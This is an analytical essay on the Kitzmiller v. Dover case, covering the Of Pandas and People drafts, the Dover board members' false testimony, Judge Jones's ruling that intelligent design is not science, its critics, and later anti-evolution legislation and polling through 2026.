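The board argued that its members could hardly have acted on a strategy they knew nothing about, a stronger objection to the Wedge Document than Forrest's private beliefs. The serving members who had voted for the policy swore that they had neither seen nor heard of the document before the lawsuit. When Thompson asked Forrest whether she had "one shred of evidence" that any of them had, she said no. The defence therefore asked Jones to disregard the document, along with Johnson's writings and the drafting history of *Of Pandas and People*.

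In footnote 5, Jones replied that the argument failed "legally and logically." In *McLean*, Overton had relied on the writings of national creation-science leaders without asking whether Arkansas education officials had read them, and the Supreme Court had adopted his analysis in *Edwards* without adding such a requirement. Overton had used those writings to determine what creation science was, which did not depend on what the officials knew. By the same reasoning, the Wedge Document was evidence of what intelligent design was, even if no Dover board member had read it.

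That reasoning is sound, but it limits what the Wedge Document can prove. The document cannot show why Buckingham voted as he did, because he had never seen it. Jones respected that limit and spent more than forty pages on the board's purpose without mentioning the document.

### The drafts of *Of Pandas and People*

The publisher of *Of Pandas and People*, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, had described itself as a Christian organisation in its articles of incorporation and tax filings. Its president, Jon Buell, tried to make it a party to the lawsuit in July 2005. He denied in court that it had the mission stated in those filings, which he had signed, and blamed lawyers and accountants for the wording. By then the parents' lawyers had obtained the foundation's early drafts of the book by subpoena.

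*Supplement to Expert Witness Report* (Forrest, 2005) lists the drafts in chronological order. The earliest, from 1983, was titled *Creation Biology Textbook Supplement*. The title changed to *Biology and Creation* in 1986, to *Biology and Origins* in 1987, and to *Of Pandas and People* in another 1987 draft. The first printed edition appeared in 1989, according to the ACLU's *Expert Witness in Kitzmiller v. Dover Says Intelligent Design is Disguised Creationism*, and the edition at issue in Dover came out in 1993. Forrest's comparison of one definition shows that little changed besides the vocabulary.

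| Version | Term defined | How life began |
|---|---|---|
| *Biology and Creation*, 1986 | "Creation" | abruptly, "through the agency of an intelligent creator" |
| *Biology and Origins*, 1987 | "Creation" | abruptly, "through the agency of an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People*, 1987 draft | "Creation" | abruptly, "through the agency of an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People*, 1993 edition | "Intelligent design" | abruptly, "through an intelligent agency" |

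All four versions went on to say that living things had appeared with their distinctive features already in place, and gave the same examples of fish with fins and birds with feathers. Wesley Elsberry of the National Center for Science Education compared the drafts by computer and found other long passages that had survived from draft to draft. In a sentence about shaping clay into living form, "creationists" became "design proponents" and "an intelligent creator" became "intelligence," but the clay image, which Forrest thought was a veiled reference to Genesis, remained.

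In court she presented a graph of how often each set of terms appeared. In *Seeing the Forrest for the trees*, a blog post for the ACLU of Pennsylvania, Hoover (2005) described a sharp fall in "creation" and its variants after the 1987 *Edwards* ruling and a sharp rise in "design." The Associated Press also reported her testimony that the 1987 drafts were revised after the Supreme Court issued the ruling that June. Jones counted about 150 uses of "creation" words that the authors had systematically replaced.

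In one draft, someone had tried to replace "creationists" with "design proponents" but pasted the new words over only the middle of the old one, leaving "cdesign proponentsists." This later became the best-known detail of the case. Jones did not mention it in his discussion of the drafts, and he had no need to. The typing error proves only that someone swapped a word, and the unchanged definition was much stronger evidence that the new word meant the same as the old one.

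Buell said in his deposition that "creation" had been only a temporary "placeholder" in an early version. Forrest pointed out that the same drafts used "creation" and "intelligent design" side by side, and defined creation as the theory that certain phenomena require intelligent causes. A reviewer of the 1983 draft had also suggested adding the word "creationist" to a paragraph "so there is no question" about which alternative to evolution the book meant. A placeholder would not usually serve that purpose. Dean Kenyon, one of the book's two authors, had defended creation science in a sworn statement for the *Edwards* case in 1986, the year of the draft called *Biology and Creation*.

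The foundation also argued that it had rejected creationism by dropping the words. Authors may legitimately change their minds after a court ruling, but if these authors had given up creationism, they would presumably have changed their account of how life began. Jones concluded from the definition that they had altered the words "without any corresponding change in content." He thought the book's history was likely the strongest evidence that intelligent design was a form of creationism.

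Two points count in the movement's favour. First, the phrase "intelligent design" was already in the 1983 draft, in a passage about the properties of water, so nobody invented it to get around *Edwards*. It replaced "creation" in 1987. Second, the drafts are evidence about only one textbook. Behe accepts that living things share common ancestors, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook's account of birds appearing abruptly with feathers. A defender could fairly say that the drafts discredited *Of Pandas and People* but not Behe's argument about the cell.

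That reply helps the wider movement more than it helped the Dover board. The board's policy did not define intelligent design, but its statement for students referred them to *Of Pandas and People* to learn what intelligent design involved. The book's definition was therefore the official one for ninth-graders in Dover.

### What the board members said and what they swore

Evidence about the board's own motives went back almost three years before the vote. Alan Bonsell joined the board at the end of 2001. At a retreat in January 2002, he raised two priorities, which the superintendent wrote down as "creationism" and "school prayer." At the next year's retreat, he said he wanted biology classes to divide their time equally between creationism and evolution. In the fall of 2003, he became the first board member to meet with the science teachers to question how they taught evolution. Afterwards,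 one teacher stopped showing videos on evolution, and another no longer had her students make an evolutionary timeline in the hallway.

Bonsell became board president in 2004 and put Buckingham in charge of the curriculum committee. The teachers wanted to buy *Biology*, a standard textbook by Kenneth Miller, who later became the parents' lead expert witness. At a public meeting on 7 June, Buckingham complained that the book was "laced with Darwinism" and asked for one that balanced evolution with creationism. He said afterwards that the country "was founded on Christianity and our students should be taught as such." A week later, his wife quoted Genesis to the board and urged people to become born-again Christians, while Buckingham and another member, Heather Geesey, said "amen." He told the audience that someone had died on a cross 2,000 years ago and asked, "Can't someone take a stand for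 him?"

Around this time "intelligent design" began to replace "creationism" in the board's discussions. The assistant superintendent, Michael Baksa, testified that as far as he knew then, the new phrase was just two words replacing the one Buckingham had been using. The chart of views on origins that Baksa gave the curriculum committee that June listed the intelligent design movement as an example of "Progressive Creationism." In July Buckingham learned about *Of Pandas and People* from Thompson, the lawyer who would later defend the board. In August Buckingham tried to hold up the purchase of *Biology* until the board agreed to buy *Pandas* as well, but he failed by one vote.

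On 26 August the district's lawyer, Stephen Russell, warned the superintendent by email that the board might lose a lawsuit. He wrote that the Thomas More Law Center "refer to the creationism issue as 'intelligent design,'" and that recent talk in Dover about putting religion back in schools would help anyone who sued. The superintendent shared the email at the next committee meeting, which Bonsell and Buckingham attended. In October the committee still adopted Bonsell's wording for the new policy, in a few minutes and without inviting the science teachers.

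At trial the board gave two secular reasons for its policy, improving science education and encouraging critical thinking. Jones compared those reasons with how the members had behaved. They had consulted no scientists or scientific organisations and had overridden their own science teachers. The only outside advice they sought was legal. They changed the course in the middle of a school year, although they normally settled such changes a year ahead. Jane Cleaver, who voted for the policy, repeatedly called intelligent design "intelligence design" on the witness stand, and Geesey said she had relied on Bonsell and Buckingham.

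The Dover board members knew little about intelligent design except that it was an alternative to evolution, and their leaders had spent months asking for creationism. A school board has no legal duty to consult scientists, as Jones acknowledged, and its members often vote on matters they only half understand. But people who adopt a theory to improve science teaching normally know something about it.

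Several defence witnesses denied that board members had made the religious remarks in June. Two newspaper reporters, two teachers, two former board members and five of the parents testified about what they had heard, and Jones believed them. He found that Buckingham, Bonsell and other defence witnesses had either contradicted themselves or "lied outright under oath" about the meetings.

The clearest lie was about who paid for the books. In October 2004 the superintendent accepted an anonymous gift of sixty copies of *Of Pandas and People*. A former board member asked at a public meeting in November who had paid for them, and got no answer. On 3 January 2005 the parents' lawyers repeatedly asked Bonsell and Buckingham the same question while the two men were under oath. Neither disclosed that Buckingham had collected $850 in donations at his church before a Sunday service. Buckingham had then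 written a cheque for that amount to Bonsell's father, who bought the books. At trial the lawyers produced the cheque, which had the book's title written on it.

Jones himself questioned Bonsell about why the money had gone through his father. Bonsell replied that his father had offered to take the matter "off the table" because another resident had been complaining at meetings about the use of funds. The January depositions were meant to help the parents decide whether to ask for an emergency order stopping the policy. They decided against it, and Jones thought the false answers at the depositions had probably contributed to that decision. Administrators read the statement to students later that month.

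The lie about the donation hid the fact that a congregation had paid for a public school's books at a board member's request. Such a lie does not in itself prove a religious purpose, since a man might hide a gift out of embarrassment or to avoid a quarrel, which was roughly Bonsell's explanation. But Jones concluded that the two men had been hiding the policy's religious purpose. Because they had lied to him about the donation, he inferred that the secular reasons they offered were equally insincere, and he called those reasons a sham and a pretext.

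The inference was weaker for the other four members who voted yes. Jones cited no evidence that they had known about the church collection, and he found that they had blindly followed Bonsell and Buckingham. Scalia had asked in *Edwards* how many members must share a forbidden motive. Jones's answer in Dover was that two were enough, because those two had designed the policy and the others gave no independent reason for supporting it.

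### Which evidence answered which question

The US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania applied the endorsement test first. Jones asked what message an informed observer, whether an adult in Dover or a ninth-grader, would take from the policy. He considered the Wedge Document, the leaders' religious writings, the *Pandas* drafts and how the administrators had presented the statement in class. Students who didn't want to hear it had to leave the room, and nobody could ask questions about it. One education expert testified that this made intelligent design look like a "secret science."

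The parents' lawyers also submitted 225 letters and 62 editorials from the two local newspapers. Jones admitted them as evidence of how the town perceived the policy, but not of why the board adopted it, since the board members had not written them. By the parents' own count, 146 letters and 45 editorials discussed the issue in religious terms. Those are large majorities, but they hardly support Jones's statement that the whole community had "consistently and unwaveringly" seen the dispute as being about teaching a religious view as science.

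The *Pandas* drafts did not fit the endorsement test well. Jones wrote that the test's reasonable observer considers publicly available evidence. The Wedge Document had been on the web since 1999, but the publisher handed over the drafts only after the subpoena, so no Dover resident could have known about them when the board voted. Jones still relied on them when he described what a reasonable observer, "adult or child," would know. The reasoning in footnote 5 was a better justification for using them, as evidence of what intelligent design was.

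Jones judged the policy's purpose under the Lemon test by what had happened in Dover, including the remarks at meetings, the ignored warnings, the hurried vote and the false testimony. The parents needed to prove only an improper purpose or an improper effect, so his finding of a religious purpose was enough to strike down the policy. He also considered its effect "in the interest of completeness," relying again on his findings under the endorsement test and adding that intelligent design was not science.

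### What the leaked memo added

The parents would almost certainly have won without the Wedge Document. Jones did not use it to decide the board's purpose, and the drafts were better evidence that intelligent design had come from creationism. The document added proof that the religious aims belonged to the institute's center and not only to individual leaders.

The leak also helped the lawyers indirectly. Forrest's book described how the center was carrying out the Wedge strategy, and she told the court that her first expert report closely followed the same research. The lawyers therefore had a witness who had spent years studying the movement's writings and could recognise the importance of the *Pandas* drafts when they arrived.

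When the Wedge Document appeared online, the Discovery Institute could choose when to reply and which passages to defend. In the Dover case, a subpoena forced Buell to hand over drafts that his foundation had never meant outsiders to see, and he had to explain them under oath. The drafts made it easier for the parents to show that intelligent design was creationism under another name. Buckingham and Bonsell had to answer specific questions about the donated books, and their answers could be checked against a bank record. Without their depositions and the cheque, the board's secular reasons might have looked merely careless, and Jones would have had less cause to call them a sham.

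## The dispute over whether motive should have counted

The Discovery Institute did not defend the Dover board's conduct. In *Intelligent Design Will Survive Kitzmiller v. Dover*, three of its affiliates, DeWolf, West and Luskin (2007), accepted that Jones had found clear religious motives on the board and that this was enough to strike down its policy. But they objected that he had also treated the beliefs and hopes of intelligent design's supporters as evidence about the theory itself.

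The Discovery Institute had already laid out the grounds for that objection in its 2004 reply about the Wedge Document. "Motives don't matter in science," its staff wrote. "Evidence does." They separated the basis of a theory, meaning the evidence and reasoning behind it, from its implications, meaning what people think follows if it is true. Behe argued from the parts of molecular machines, and Meyer from the information in DNA. Neither used God as a premise, even if both welcomed a conclusion that suited their faith. On this view, critics who quoted the fellows' religious hopes had not addressed their arguments.

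DeWolf and colleagues' best example was Richard Dawkins, who had praised Darwin's theory for allowing a person "to be an intellectually fulfilled atheist." They argued that if welcome religious consequences disqualified design, Dawkins's praise should disqualify evolution too, which no biologist would accept. They found a more awkward example in early editions of a textbook by Kenneth Miller, the parents' lead expert, which stated that accepting Darwin's theory "required believing in philosophical materialism." Miller is a Catholic who thinks evolution fits his faith, and he testified that not everything a scientist writes is a scientific statement. DeWolf and colleagues wanted Jones to apply the same distinction to William Dembski's writing.

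Rejecting a claim because of its proponent's motives is an example of the genetic fallacy. Steven Weinberg, a physicist whom the board's lawyer had quoted at trial, hoped that science would help end religion. He also helped develop a theory uniting electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, and physicists later detected the particles it predicted. A religious believer who rejected the theory because of Weinberg's hopes would be making this mistake, since those hopes have no bearing on whether the particles exist.

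This is a good argument about claims about the natural world, but it did not help the Dover board, because the court had to consider why the board had acted. It also fails wherever religion is part of a theory's basis. Jones quoted Dembski as saying that Christ is "never an addendum to a scientific theory but always a completion." That is weak evidence against intelligent design, because Dembski was talking about scientific theories in general, and he wrote in the same book that a scientist can study the world without reference to Christ. His remark equating intelligent design with the theology of John's Gospel was much harder to explain away.

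### The ruling that intelligent design is not science

Jones relied on more than motive. In his written opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, he spent about twenty-five pages on whether intelligent design is science. He wrote that its arguments "may be true" but took no position on that. He gave three grounds for concluding that it was not science and thought any one of them was sufficient.

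Jones's first ground was that intelligent design invokes and permits supernatural causes. The parents' experts testified that since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries scientists have looked only for natural explanations that others can test, a rule known as methodological naturalism. Miller defended the rule as practical, because once people attribute something to a supernatural force that no test could rule out, they have no reason to keep looking. Behe, an expert for the board, agreed that his broader definition of science would also include astrology. Minnich, another of the board's experts, accepted that scientists would have to relax their rules for intelligent design to qualify as science.

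The second ground was a false choice that Overton had already identified in creation science, whose supporters counted any evidence against evolution as evidence for creation. Jones saw the same reasoning in Behe's central argument, irreducible complexity. A system is irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when it loses any one of them. Behe reasoned that natural selection could not build such a system gradually, because an incomplete version would do nothing, leaving selection nothing to favour. Jones replied that this argument, even if correct, would count only against evolution, not for design. Minnich had testified that irreducible complexity "is not a test of intelligent design; it's a test of evolution."

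Third, Jones found that scientists had refuted the movement's attacks on evolution. An incomplete system can still be useful if it does a different job, as the bones of the mammalian middle ear did when they were part of the jaw. Miller pointed to a simpler working structure in bacteria as a possible forerunner of the flagellum, the rotating tail that was Behe's favourite example. Behe had also called the chain of reactions that clots blood irreducibly complex, but whale and dolphin blood clots without one of the chain's parts, and puffer fish blood clots without three. In 1996 he had claimed that science would never explain how the immune system evolved. The parents' lawyers showed him fifty-eight papers and nine books on the subject, and he replied that they were still not enough. Jones thought Behe was demanding an unreasonable amount of proof.

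Jones also considered the positive argument for intelligent design, that people infer design when parts seem arranged for a purpose. People recognise manufactured objects because they know what human makers can do and how those makers work. Proponents of intelligent design did not say who designed life or how, and living things, unlike watches, reproduce and evolve. When lawyers pressed Behe on these differences, he answered that the inference still works in science fiction movies.

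Jones added that the movement had no research to show. Behe admitted that no peer-reviewed article by a design advocate had used experiments or calculations to explain rigorously how any biological system was designed. He and Minnich had both proposed testing whether bacteria could develop a flagellum in the laboratory, but neither had done it.

None of this evidence depends on what anyone believed about God, but Jones still brought motive into the scientific part of his opinion. He cited the Wedge Document's goals, including the phrase he misquoted, to show that the movement wanted to change the rules of science. This was reasonable, since Minnich had acknowledged that the rules would have to change. Jones's argument was weaker when he wrote that Behe had "likely" redefined the clotting system to avoid contrary evidence. Jones also found that the new definition had no scientific justification,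 which was enough reason to reject it. Had it been justified, Behe's wish to avoid the evidence from whales would not have counted against it.

### How well the ruling stands up

DeWolf and his co-authors disputed every ground Jones gave. They noted that *Of Pandas and People* left open whether the designer was natural or supernatural, because science could not settle the question. They argued that permitting a supernatural cause cannot make a theory unscientific, since Miller thinks evolution leaves room for God too. They were right that permitting a supernatural cause is not enough, but Jones had also written that intelligent design invokes the supernatural. The textbook described fish and birds appearing abruptly with their features complete, and Behe had written that it was "implausible that the designer is a natural entity."

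The institute's authors replied that "abruptly" only described the fossil record, and quoted the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould on abrupt transitions between major groups. The political scientist Peter Irons, a friend of Gould's, answered them in *Disaster in Dover* (2007), published in the same issue of the *Montana Law Review*. He pointed out that Gould's abrupt transitions took thousands or tens of thousands of years, which is fast only compared with the millions of years a species typically survives. Gould's remarks therefore did not support the idea that birds began with their feathers already in place.

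DeWolf and colleagues answered the charge of a false choice by citing a paper by Minnich and Meyer. It argued that intelligence played a part in every case where people know how an irreducibly complex system arose, so design is the best explanation for such systems whose origin is unknown. This positive argument answers the complaint that design advocates only attack evolution. But the known cases are things people made, so the argument depends on the same comparison between organisms and human artefacts that Jones had rejected.

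The critics' strongest objection was to the third ground. Bradley Monton, a philosopher at the University of Kentucky, argued that a theory can be wrong and still be scientific. Einstein's physics superseded Newton's, yet schools still teach Newton's laws as science. If whale blood disproved Behe's claim about clotting, then the claim was testable, as people expect scientific claims to be. Jones partly recognised this when he wrote that irreducible complexity was testable but intelligent design was not. He should not have treated refutation as enough to make something unscientific.

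He also overstated the lack of publications when he wrote of a "complete absence" of peer-reviewed work supporting intelligent design. Witnesses had discussed a 2004 article by Meyer in the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*. The society later disowned the article and said the editor had not followed its usual practices, but its president confirmed that reviewers had examined it. Irons replied that most of the publications on the institute's list only discussed other people's research. Meyer's article did not change Behe's admission about experiments and calculations, which was more damaging than any count of articles.

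Minnich had at least done experiments, disabling genes in his own laboratory and presenting the results as evidence that the flagellum needs all thirty-five of its genes. Jones did not mention this work, and the institute's authors were entitled to complain. But the results show only what a flagellum needs today, which does not settle the dispute over how it came to exist. Behe himself had acknowledged this gap in 2001, when he wrote that his definition concerned removing parts from a working system, whereas evolution would have to bring the parts together.

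DeWolf and his co-authors also reported that 5,458 of the 6,004 words in Jones's section on science, about 91 percent, came almost verbatim from the findings the parents' lawyers had proposed. Copying on that scale is a reason to doubt how independently Jones weighed the scientific testimony, but it does not show that the findings were wrong. Dismissing the evidence about whales because the parents' lawyers had drafted the paragraph would also be a genetic fallacy.

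### Whether Jones needed to decide the question

In *Edwards* the Supreme Court stopped once it found a religious purpose, and saw no use in a later "battle of the experts." DeWolf and his co-authors thought Jones should have done the same, as did Jay Wexler, a Boston University law professor and critic of intelligent design. Wexler called the science ruling "unnecessary, unconvincing, not particularly suited to the judicial role," and thought it might endanger science and religious freedom. Jones said he ruled on whether intelligent design is science because the question was essential to his decision and because he hoped to spare other courts another long trial about it.

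Irons agreed that the question of whether intelligent design was science was essential. If it were real science, he argued, it might belong in biology classes, and the board's religious motives would not matter. He compared this to a civil rights law, which stands because its purpose is secular, even though some legislators may vote for it because they believe discrimination is a sin. DeWolf, West and Luskin (2007), in *Rebuttal to Irons*, replied that under the Supreme Court's decisions a sham purpose made a policy unconstitutional, whether or not intelligent design was science.

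The institute was right about the law as it then stood. The legislators in Irons's example have a real secular purpose alongside their religious one, and Jones had found that the Dover board did not. Still, a theory's scientific standing is relevant to whether a stated purpose is a sham. A school board's reasons are more open to question when it picks a theory with no research behind it than when it votes to teach well-supported biology.

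The institute's demand for equal treatment also depended on whether intelligent design was a scientific theory. Courts let schools teach evolution even though it offends some believers, because they regard that offence as a side effect of teaching science. DeWolf and colleagues wanted judges to treat the religious implications of intelligent design the same way. But that rule protects scientific theories, so a judge would first have to decide whether intelligent design was one. The institute's brief to Jones had suggested that courts might be unable to settle that question.

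The two sides then argued about whose motives deserved attention. Irons thought Jones had been right to treat atheists and believers differently. He wrote that Dawkins had accepted evolution first and become an atheist because of it, whereas most design advocates started from their faith. DeWolf and colleagues answered that Behe's Catholicism had allowed him to accept Darwinian evolution, and that Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had admitted wanting to disprove religion. But the order in which people formed their beliefs cannot show that their work is unscientific, though it might justify checking that work more carefully.

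Neither side followed the rule that motives don't matter. Irons spent pages on the institute's donors and the religious beliefs of its fellows. John West, one of the institute's three authors, had responded to the ruling with blog posts that accused Jones of "delusions of grandeur." As Irons recounted, West also brought up the abortion views of Jones's political mentor and Jones's work as a public defender for a man who had murdered a child. None of that was relevant to whether Jones had read the evidence correctly.

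### The philosophers' objection

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought the board's defeat was "probably inevitable" because some of its members had talked so recklessly about putting religion into the classroom. But in *Public education and intelligent design* he wrote that the trial had revealed an unhealthy intellectual situation. He found the wish to protect science teaching from religious orthodoxy understandable, but thought it had produced a "counterorthodoxy."

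Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, had raised a more specific objection to Overton's ruling in 1982. He argued that scientists had tested creation scientists' claims about a young earth and a global flood and found them false, so calling the claims unscientific was inaccurate and drew attention away from the evidence against them. He later wrote that no line between science and nonscience "would win assent from a majority of philosophers," a remark that DeWolf and his co-authors used against Jones. But the remark gives intelligent design little help, because Laudan wanted people to judge such theories on the evidence, and the evidence at trial went badly for Behe.

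Lawyers still had a reason to want a definition of science. The Establishment Clause does not forbid schools to teach bad science, so the parents could not have won by proving that Behe was mistaken. They needed to show that the policy promoted religion. A finding that intelligent design was not science seemed to help, but it was not enough, because schools may also teach history and poetry, which are not science. Jones still needed evidence that intelligent design was a religious idea, and the best he had was the history of *Of Pandas and People*. Together with the board's sham reasons, that history supported his decision without any general definition of science. The testimony about whales and jawbones was still useful to a teacher deciding what belonged in a biology course.

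### What evidence of motive can establish

Motive can show that a government act is a pretext, and considering it is not a genetic fallacy when the legal test depends on why officials acted. The best evidence of motive comes from the officials themselves, as it did in Dover. In Cobb County, Georgia, a school board's stickers on biology textbooks called evolution "a theory, not a fact" and asked students to approach it with an open mind. A federal judge ruled early in 2005 that the stickers endorsed religion because religious opponents of evolution had supported them, according to Education Next's *A Setback in Dover*. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2006 because the trial record was incomplete. If supporters' beliefs were enough to condemn a policy, the civil rights laws in Irons's example could be condemned too.

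Motive can also lower trust in testimony. Jones disbelieved Bonsell's and Buckingham's secular reasons partly because they had lied about the donated books. A strong wish for a particular result is a milder reason for caution, and it applied to witnesses on both sides, including Forrest, a secular humanist. It should matter more when the listener has to rely more on the speaker. Most school board members cannot judge whether a flagellum could have evolved, so they have to decide whom to believe. If an organisation tells donors that it wants people to see nature as God's creation, but tells schools only about gaps in the evidence, a board member has good reason to get a second opinion. She would commit the genetic fallacy only if she concluded from this difference that the organisation's claims about biology were wrong.

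Motive cannot refute evidence that other people can check. Biologists reported in 1969 that whale and dolphin blood clots without one of the usual parts, and molecular tests confirmed it in 1998. Neither Behe's faith nor Miller's affects that result. If the studies had supported Behe, the Wedge Document would not have been evidence against them.

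## What exposure changed for intelligent design, and what it did not, 2005 to 2026

On 8 November 2005, four days after the trial ended and six weeks before the ruling, Dover's voters rejected all eight board members who had supported the intelligent design policy and were standing for election. Baker (2025) called the vote close in *Of Pandas and Science Curriculum*. The winning campaign began early that year, when parents and school staff met in a church basement to look for candidates. Their slate, Dover CARES, had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Campaigners put up signs and talked to people on their porches, and Steven Stough, one of the parents who had sued, printed out trial transcripts to help make his case.

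Some voters therefore knew what Bonsell and Buckingham had said under oath about the donated books when they voted. But the campaign had started months before anyone testified, and residents had other reasons to want a new board, including the cost of the lawsuit and the reporters it had brought to town. In a close election, any of these could have decided the result. Lauri Lebo, who covered the trial for the *York Daily Record*, later wrote in the National Center for Science Education's *Two decades ago, Dover showed how to win elections in conservative towns* that most people involved thought the trial had changed few minds.

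The new board agreed with Jones and did not appeal. That ended the policy in Dover, but it also meant no higher court reviewed his opinion, which had no formal authority outside one of Pennsylvania's three federal court districts.

### School officials and the cost of losing

Officials elsewhere could disregard the opinion, but they had reason to notice the cost of the case. Under federal civil rights law, a school district that loses such a case usually has to pay the other side's lawyers. Dover's taxpayers owed $1 million, and would have owed more if the parents' lawyers had not reduced their claim to spare the town. The Thomas More Law Center had represented the board free of charge, but that did not cover the parents' legal fees. Lebo recalled that the center's lawyer had told board members they were "leading a revolution in evolution" that would reach the Supreme Court.

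Jones also wanted other school boards to read his opinion. He told Baker that he wrote at such length because he could see others heading the same way: "Let them read what I saw and understand why this doesn't work."

Ohio's state board of education reacted to the ruling within two months. In February 2006 it voted 11 to 4 to delete a call for "critical analysis" of evolution from the state's science standards, along with a model lesson on the subject. The Discovery Institute had held up Ohio as an example of the approach it favoured. The standards did not require intelligent design, so the ruling did not cover them, but Jones had described the tactic of teaching the controversy instead of intelligent design as "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard." A month earlier, a school district in Lebec, California, had dropped a philosophy elective on intelligent design within days of a lawsuit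 by parents.

Kansas is weaker evidence of the ruling's influence. On the day of the Dover election, the Kansas state board voted 6 to 4 for standards that questioned evolution and no longer limited science to natural explanations. Voters changed the board's majority in 2006, and the new majority reversed the standards in February 2007. But Kansas had gone through the same cycle before Dover, when a conservative board removed most of the material on evolution in 1999 and the next board restored it in 2001. The ruling may have helped the moderates in the later dispute, but they had already prevailed once without it.

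Witold Walczak, one of the parents' lawyers, wrote in a retrospective for the ACLU of Pennsylvania that the ruling did not eliminate the movement but "effectively stopped other public schools nationwide" from adding intelligent design to science classes. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the other side describes the outcome in much the same way. Casey Luskin, a lawyer and geologist who is now associate director of the institute's center, said in *Casey Luskin* (2025), an episode of the institute's podcast ID the Future, that no later lawsuit had concerned intelligent design in a public school curriculum. He overlooked the California elective, which never reached a ruling. Luskin correctly called the national legal question unsettled, but for twenty years hardly any school board has been willing to pay for a lawsuit that might settle it.

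### Bills without the name

State legislators who wanted to challenge evolution had begun to avoid the term "intelligent design" before Jones ruled, and his ruling gave them more reason to do so. In 2008 Louisiana passed a law letting teachers use supplementary materials to help students critique scientific theories. It lists evolution, the origins of life, global warming and human cloning as examples. Tennessee followed in 2012 with a law protecting teachers who discuss the strengths and weaknesses of theories on a similar list of topics. Governor Bill Haslam let it take effect without his signature. Neither law mentions creation or a designer, and both disclaim any religious purpose.

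Nick Matzke, who advised the Dover parents' lawyers while working for the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) and later became an evolutionary biologist, set out to trace the origins of such bills. In Scientific American's *Antievolution Legislation Shows Descent with Modification*, he explained that he lined up the bills' texts, coded every difference between them, and ran the results through the programs biologists use to build family trees from DNA. If two bills share an unusual phrase that older ones lack, their drafters probably took it from a common source, and enough shared changes reveal the order of copying. Matzke told CityLab that he could say one bill was copied from another "with greater than 90 percent probability."

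Matzke's study appeared online in *Science* in December 2015 and in print the following month. According to the National Center for Science Education's *Matzke's Kitzmas tree!*, it placed seventy-five bills and policies on one tree, with a series of Alabama bills as their common ancestor. IFLScience put the number at sixty-five, after Matzke had excluded texts too short to compare. The Alabama bills were "academic freedom acts," which protected teachers who presented criticism of evolution. A later branch, the "science education acts," also covered climate change, which could attract conservatives who cared little about Genesis. Louisiana's and Tennessee's laws belong to this branch. Boing Boing's *The evolution of anti-evolution bills* (2015) reported that legislators introduced only one academic freedom act after 2011, but five science education acts in 2015 alone.

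Copying does not show a religious purpose. Legislators borrow bills on all kinds of subjects, and a Tennessee law is not religious merely because its wording goes back to Alabama. For evidence of purpose, Matzke relied on statements in the legislation or by its sponsors. NIMBioS, a research institute where he had worked, reported that these statements let him tie most of the bills to creationism, although the bills usually avoided mentioning it. The statements show what particular sponsors wanted, much as Senator Keith's remarks did in Louisiana in the 1980s, but they show less about the colleagues who voted with them. NCSE, which campaigns against such bills, collected the data for the study, but the bills are public and a sceptic could repeat the analysis.

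The new bills would also be harder to attack in court than *Of Pandas and People* was. Its authors changed a word between drafts but kept the definition, so Forrest could set the old and new versions side by side. The Louisiana and Tennessee laws give no account of how life began, so a parent who sued would probably have to find a teacher using the law to teach creationism, or prove the legislature's purpose from its members' remarks.

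Randall Wenger, a lawyer, had tried to bring the publisher of *Of Pandas and People* into the Dover case. At a conference in 2005, Lebo reported, he told pastors that the board might not have lost if its members had kept quiet about their religious motives, and that their side needed to be "clever as serpents." The next year he started the Independence Law Center, which offers free legal help to school boards. In 2023, with support from a local church, five conservative Christian newcomers swept Dover's board election, and the board soon signed a contract with Wenger's firm. The firm had policies ready on library books and transgender students, which were the region's main disputes by then. The board's opponents failed to win back control in 2025.

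Exposure in Dover hurt officials because they had talked openly about their religious aims. This gave other officials a reason to say less about such aims, but not to give them up.

### The law since 2022

The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Kennedy v. Bremerton*, about a football coach who prayed on the field, removed both tests Jones had used. That year Jones called the Lemon test "hardly perfect" but a sound way to evaluate the Dover case, in remarks quoted by Braterman, a retired chemist who campaigns against creationism in schools. Jones expected judges, who now had to rely on history, to reach "increasingly disparate decisions," and he expected the Supreme Court to allow much more religion in public life.

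History offers little guidance on biology lessons. The justices had already remarked in *Edwards* that it was of limited use for questions about religion in public schools, because such schools barely existed when the Constitution was adopted. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Edwards*, so a state still may not require schools to teach creation science. But it has become uncertain how much weight a judge may give a school board's motives. If judges stop considering a policy's purpose and message, a leaked memo could prove a religious goal conclusively and still have little effect on the outcome of a case.

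Jones has said he would decide the case the same way today, and in December 2025 he told a Harrisburg television station that it had been a rout, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The judge in Kitzmiller v. Dover reminisces*. Braterman was less confident of the same outcome, because other judges might rule differently and the Dover board's conduct had made the case unusually easy. He also pointed to school vouchers, which let parents spend public money at private schools, where the Establishment Clause does not apply. Some of these schools in Alabama use textbooks that describe evolution as satanically inspired.

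Legislators have tested the new limits cautiously. In March 2024, West Virginia adopted a law that forbids school officials to stop teachers from discussing "scientific theories" of how the universe or life came to exist. The original bill explicitly allowed teachers to teach intelligent design, but legislators removed the term before passing it. The law does not define a scientific theory. A teacher who brought up intelligent design could claim the law's protection, and a principal could reply that the only federal court to examine whether intelligent design is science found that it is not. A 2025 bill in North Dakota would have added intelligent design to the state's science standards, but it did not pass.

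### What the public believed and what teachers taught

The leak and the ruling had no visible effect on what Americans told pollsters about human origins. Since 1982 the polling company Gallup has asked people which of three statements comes closest to their views. These are some of the results that Gallup (2024) published:

| Poll | God created humans in their present form within about 10,000 years | Humans evolved, with God guiding | Humans evolved, and God had no part |
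|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 44% | 38% | 9% |
| November 1997 | 44% | 39% | 10% |
| August 1999 | 47% | 40% | 9% |
| November 2004 | 45% | 38% | 13% |
| May 2006 | 46% | 36% | 13% |
| May 2012 | 46% | 32% | 15% |
| June 2019 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| May 2024 | 37% | 34% | 24% |

Belief in recent creation was slightly higher in the first poll after the leak than in the last one before it. It was 45% the month after the Dover board adopted its policy and 46% five months after Jones struck the policy down. Gallup put the margin of error for its 2024 sample at four percentage points, so differences this small may be due to chance.

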